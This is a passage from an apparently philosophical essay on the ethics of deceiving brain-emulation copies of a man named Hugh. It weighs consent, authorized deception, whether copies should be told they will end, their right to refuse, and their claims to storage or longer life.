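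The timing of Hugh's consent also matters. If he signs before the scan, every copy remembers signing, so its consent is about as good as anyone's. But it also knows there will be copies and can suspect it is one.

If Hugh is scanned on Monday and signs on Tuesday, the copies don't remember the signing, so the secret is much safer. But the copies separated from him before he signed, so he has no more right to sign for them than a twin brother would.

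The designer could also have Hugh sign before the scan and then, with his permission, erase the memory from the copies. This case is harder to judge. A patient who forgets signing a consent form because of a sedative has still consented to the operation, but the patient wakes up afterwards and can ask what happened. Psychologists must also normally tell participants that they may leave a study after it has begun, and a copy that doesn't know it is in a study can't leave, even if it has consented.

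All of this assumes that Hugh's consent can count as the copy's. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or another instance of the same one. If the copy is another instance of Hugh, his agreement binds it. Bostrom and Shulman lend this view some support by pointing out that we hold people responsible for what they did in the past, and that closely related AI instances might share rights and responsibilities in a similar way.

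If the copy is a new person, Hugh has consented on somebody else's behalf. Guardians do this for people who can't decide for themselves, but the copy is a competent adult, and the designer could ask it.

This question also affects how badly a copy would take the truth. If Hugh believes that his copies are just more of him, and that stopping tonight means losing a day's memories, he has good reason to think his consent covers them. His copies will believe the same thing, so the designer can probably tell them what they are without upsetting them much. If Hugh believes instead that each copy is a new person who will die tonight, the truth would be terrible for a copy to hear, but by his own standards he had no right to consent for them. A designer therefore can't easily claim both that Hugh's consent covers the copies and that they need protection from the truth. This argument doesn't apply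 to a designer who hides the truth only to keep Hugh's judgment normal.

Before relying on Hugh's consent, the designer should ask him whether he would sign if he were certain to wake up as a copy, since almost everyone who remembers signing will be one. If he would agree only because he assumes he will go home, his signature is weak evidence of what the copies would accept.

"Lena", a short story by qntm, depicts what might follow from such a signature. It takes the form of an encyclopedia article about a brain scan of a researcher called Miguel Acevedo. People all over the world run copies of the scan to do their work. The copies know that they are uploads, but their operators lie to them about the date, because the copies cooperate best when they think it is 2033 and brain emulation is still new and exciting. Acevedo comes to regret the scan bitterly. The story is fiction and proves nothing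 about real emulations, but it illustrates two problems with relying on the original's consent. The first is that he can change his mind while every new copy starts out as willing as he was on the day of the scan. The second is that a copy that knows it is a copy may still be badly deceived about what has happened since.

### Agreeing to be misled

Medical researchers can partly resolve the conflict between consent and secrecy through what the bioethicists Wendler and Miller call authorized deception. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* explains that researchers tell people before they volunteer that the study's description will or may be misleading in some respects, so they can decide whether to take part on those terms. In one study of the drug dexamfetamine, the consent form warned that some of the information or instructions might be inaccurate, though the paper suggests that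 even this didn't go far enough.

*Honesty in Human Subject Research* treats such an agreement as waiving a right, and quotes a model form by Wendler and Miller. The form states that the investigators have deliberately misdescribed or left out parts of the study because they couldn't do it otherwise. It also states that an independent ethics panel has found the form's account of the major risks and benefits accurate, and that the investigator will explain the misdescribed parts at the end. Similarly, US research rules, as published by the Social Security Administration, include an exemption for harmless studies, such as having people solve puzzles or play an online game. If researchers mislead people about the study's nature or purposes, the exemption applies only if those people agreed beforehand to be misled.

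Asking for general consent in advance is the best way out of the dilemma about memory, because a copy can remember agreeing to be deceived without remembering what the lie was. Hugh could sign a form saying that some of what he or his copies hear during the project will be false. Every copy would remember signing it and would have consented as fully as a participant in a drug trial.

But under Wendler and Miller's form, the designer would have to disclose that the copies will end, since ending tonight is surely a major risk. The designer could leave out only which Hugh the reader will turn out to be. Because the form also includes a promise of an explanation, the designer would have to keep each copy running long enough to give it one.

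*Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* describes some further drawbacks. Participants would try to guess what the researchers had misdescribed, which might affect the results unpredictably, and knowing about the deception might make them anxious. It may also be impossible to judge the risks without asking the participants, because people object to different things. This last problem is smaller in a tree, since there is only one person to ask. The guessing would be worse, because a man who has agreed to be scanned and lied to will soon wonder whether he is a copy.

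The designer could try to distract him with other possible lies, about the phone, the date or the purpose of the question. This would help very little if he knew a billion copies were running, because he would already have reason to think he was one of them.

The more fully Hugh authorizes the deception, the less it deceives his copies. If the form says that copies will end tonight and that each will be told it is the original, a copy that remembers the form will learn nothing from being told so. Honest authorization leaves the copies in much the same doubt as the open-status notice does, so a designer can't use it to get the judgment of a man who is sure he is at home.

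Authorized deception works much better for smaller lies. Trouche and colleagues' results suggest that Hugh might check the machine's replies more carefully if he thought a stranger had written them. He could agree before the scan that the replies might carry a false name. His copies would know they couldn't rely on the names, but they wouldn't lose anything they needed to decide how to spend their day.

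A designer could also ask copies afterwards whether they minded being deceived. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a similar safeguard against harmful changes to digital minds, in which an earlier saved version of a mind could observe the effects of a change and then approve or veto it. The designer could deceive a few hundred copies, keep them running, then tell them everything and ask. Their answers would be unusually good evidence of whether the other copies would mind, because all the copies are the same man from the same scan.

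This still wouldn't be consent. A few hundred copies could all say they didn't mind even though millions of others in a large tree would object, just as a small trial could miss the copies who behave erratically. The copies who answered would also know they were going to live on, which makes a lie easier to forgive.

### When the truth would be crueller

Telling a copy the truth may be less kind than it has looked so far. Suppose the note on the desk reads, "You are a copy. You will stop at six o'clock. Your question is below." The copy then spends the day in dread instead of having an ordinary Tuesday, and it can't refuse, go home or speak to anyone it loves. A patient who gets bad news from a doctor can at least make plans, but this copy has nothing to plan. Telling it may improve its estimate of the tunnel, but that benefits the people who read the answer rather than the copy.

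If the news caused each copy just one hour of distress, the copies in cousin_it's tree would suffer about 127,000 years of distress in total. The similarity of their experiences wouldn't reduce that total, according to Bostrom and Shulman, who hold that running a program twice produces twice as much conscious experience.

Research ethics gives this argument some support. The American Psychological Association's code lets psychologists delay or withhold an explanation for humane reasons, as long as they take reasonable steps to reduce the risk of harm. A designer who knew that Hugh was terrified of death, and who could offer his copies nothing, might be right not to tell existing copies that they are copies.

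If the designer expects copies to find the truth unbearable, that is a good reason not to create them. Bostrom and Shulman propose that if an AI can judge whether its own creation was a good thing, its makers should build and treat it so that it will probably think it was. Creating a copy that would be horrified to learn what it was fails this test, even if the copy never finds out.

Silence is also convenient for the designer, which makes it hard to tell kindness from self-interest. One test is whether the designer would still keep quiet if silence made the answers worse. If not, sparing the copy's feelings isn't the real reason for the silence.

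The argument about cruelty also assumes that a copy would rather not know, and the designer can ask Hugh whether that is true. Some people at risk of an inherited disease prefer not to take the test, and he may feel the same way. If he asks the designer not to tell his copies, they will remember making that request. A copy that finds no note will then know that it might be a copy, but also that nobody has lied to it.

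A sealed envelope on every desk, including the original's, would let each Hugh choose whether to learn if he was a copy and what would happen that evening. He could leave it closed and get on with his work, or open it if wondering kept him from concentrating. No author seems to have proposed this. The day would not be an ordinary one, and copies who opened the envelope might answer differently from those who didn't, but nobody else would have to decide how much of the truth Hugh could handle.

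A mind might also know what it is and be glad. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious scientific instrument that wants more than anything to dive into the sun and send back its findings. In Bradley and Saad's retelling, Sun Probe knows that its makers gave it this desire and joyfully approves, so nobody has deceived it. But Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that if the mission were trivial enough, Sun Probe would lack self-respect, and making it would be wrong for that reason. They also worry that a mind built to be so willing may have no chance to reflect on its values and change them.

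Hugh wasn't built to want anything, so he can reflect as well as anyone. The point about self-respect still applies to him, because most nodes are on the bottom level, where the questions are smallest. Hugh might gladly give a day, and a copy's whole future, to working out how a powerful AI should treat people. But a copy that understood its own worth could reasonably object to ending after a day spent on the price of steel, even if that price was a small part of an important question.

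### What a designer would owe besides the truth

If a copy learns what it is, it should also be able to act on that knowledge. It would first need a right to stop. Human participants can refuse to take part or leave halfway through, and a copy that has just learned it will end tonight has more reason than most of them to want that right.

For the right to refuse to be real, the designer would have to promise that copies who refuse get at least as much time, and as good a day, as copies who answer. A copy that expects to end immediately if it refuses will probably work. The designer also couldn't respond to a refusal by starting another copy with the same question, since that copy is the same man and would probably refuse too. If most of the first hundred copies refused, the designer would have learned that Hugh's consent before the scan didn't reflect what he wanted once he was a copy, and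 should stop building the tree.

Storing a copy takes fewer resources than continuing to run it, so storage is easier to promise than continued life. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving the states of early AIs so that they can receive benefits later, when there is less need for strict safety measures. If the emulation is deterministic, the designer would need to keep only the scan that all Hugh's copies started from and a record of what each copy read, saw and heard to be able to recreate any copy as it was at six o'clock. But this would mean running the copy's day again, including any distress, so it would be kinder to save the final state of copies who had a bad day.

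Bradley and Saad are sceptical of backups. They think saving Emma at intervals would reduce the risk of wrongly destroying her only by creating more of her, and they ask what would ensure that nobody eventually destroys the backups too. A stored copy of Hugh also gains nothing until somebody runs it. A designer who promises storage is therefore promising that someone will pay to run the copy later, perhaps long after the project's money has run out.

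Shulman and Bostrom point out that short-lived digital minds could be psychologically mature and capable of living for a very long time, yet expect to exist only briefly. If dying young is a great loss when you could have lived long, or very unfair when others do live long, they argue, these minds may have an especially strong claim to a longer life or some other compensation. A copy of Hugh fits this description well, because it has a grown man's plans and attachments but is less than a day old.

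Letting every copy in cousin_it's tree continue for another forty years would take about 44 billion years of emulated life, roughly 15,000 times as much as the tree's work. Running the retired copies slowly, as in Karnofsky's story, would spread the computation over more calendar years without reducing it. A tree with only two levels below the root has 110 copies, who would need 4,400 years of emulated life in total.

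Hugh may not want forty years for each copy. If he sees a copy's day as a day he will forget, he may ask only for a good lunch and an interesting question. If he sees each copy as a new person, he might want every copy to have a future, even if that means making 110 copies instead of a billion. The designer should ask him before the scan, while he can still limit the number of copies.
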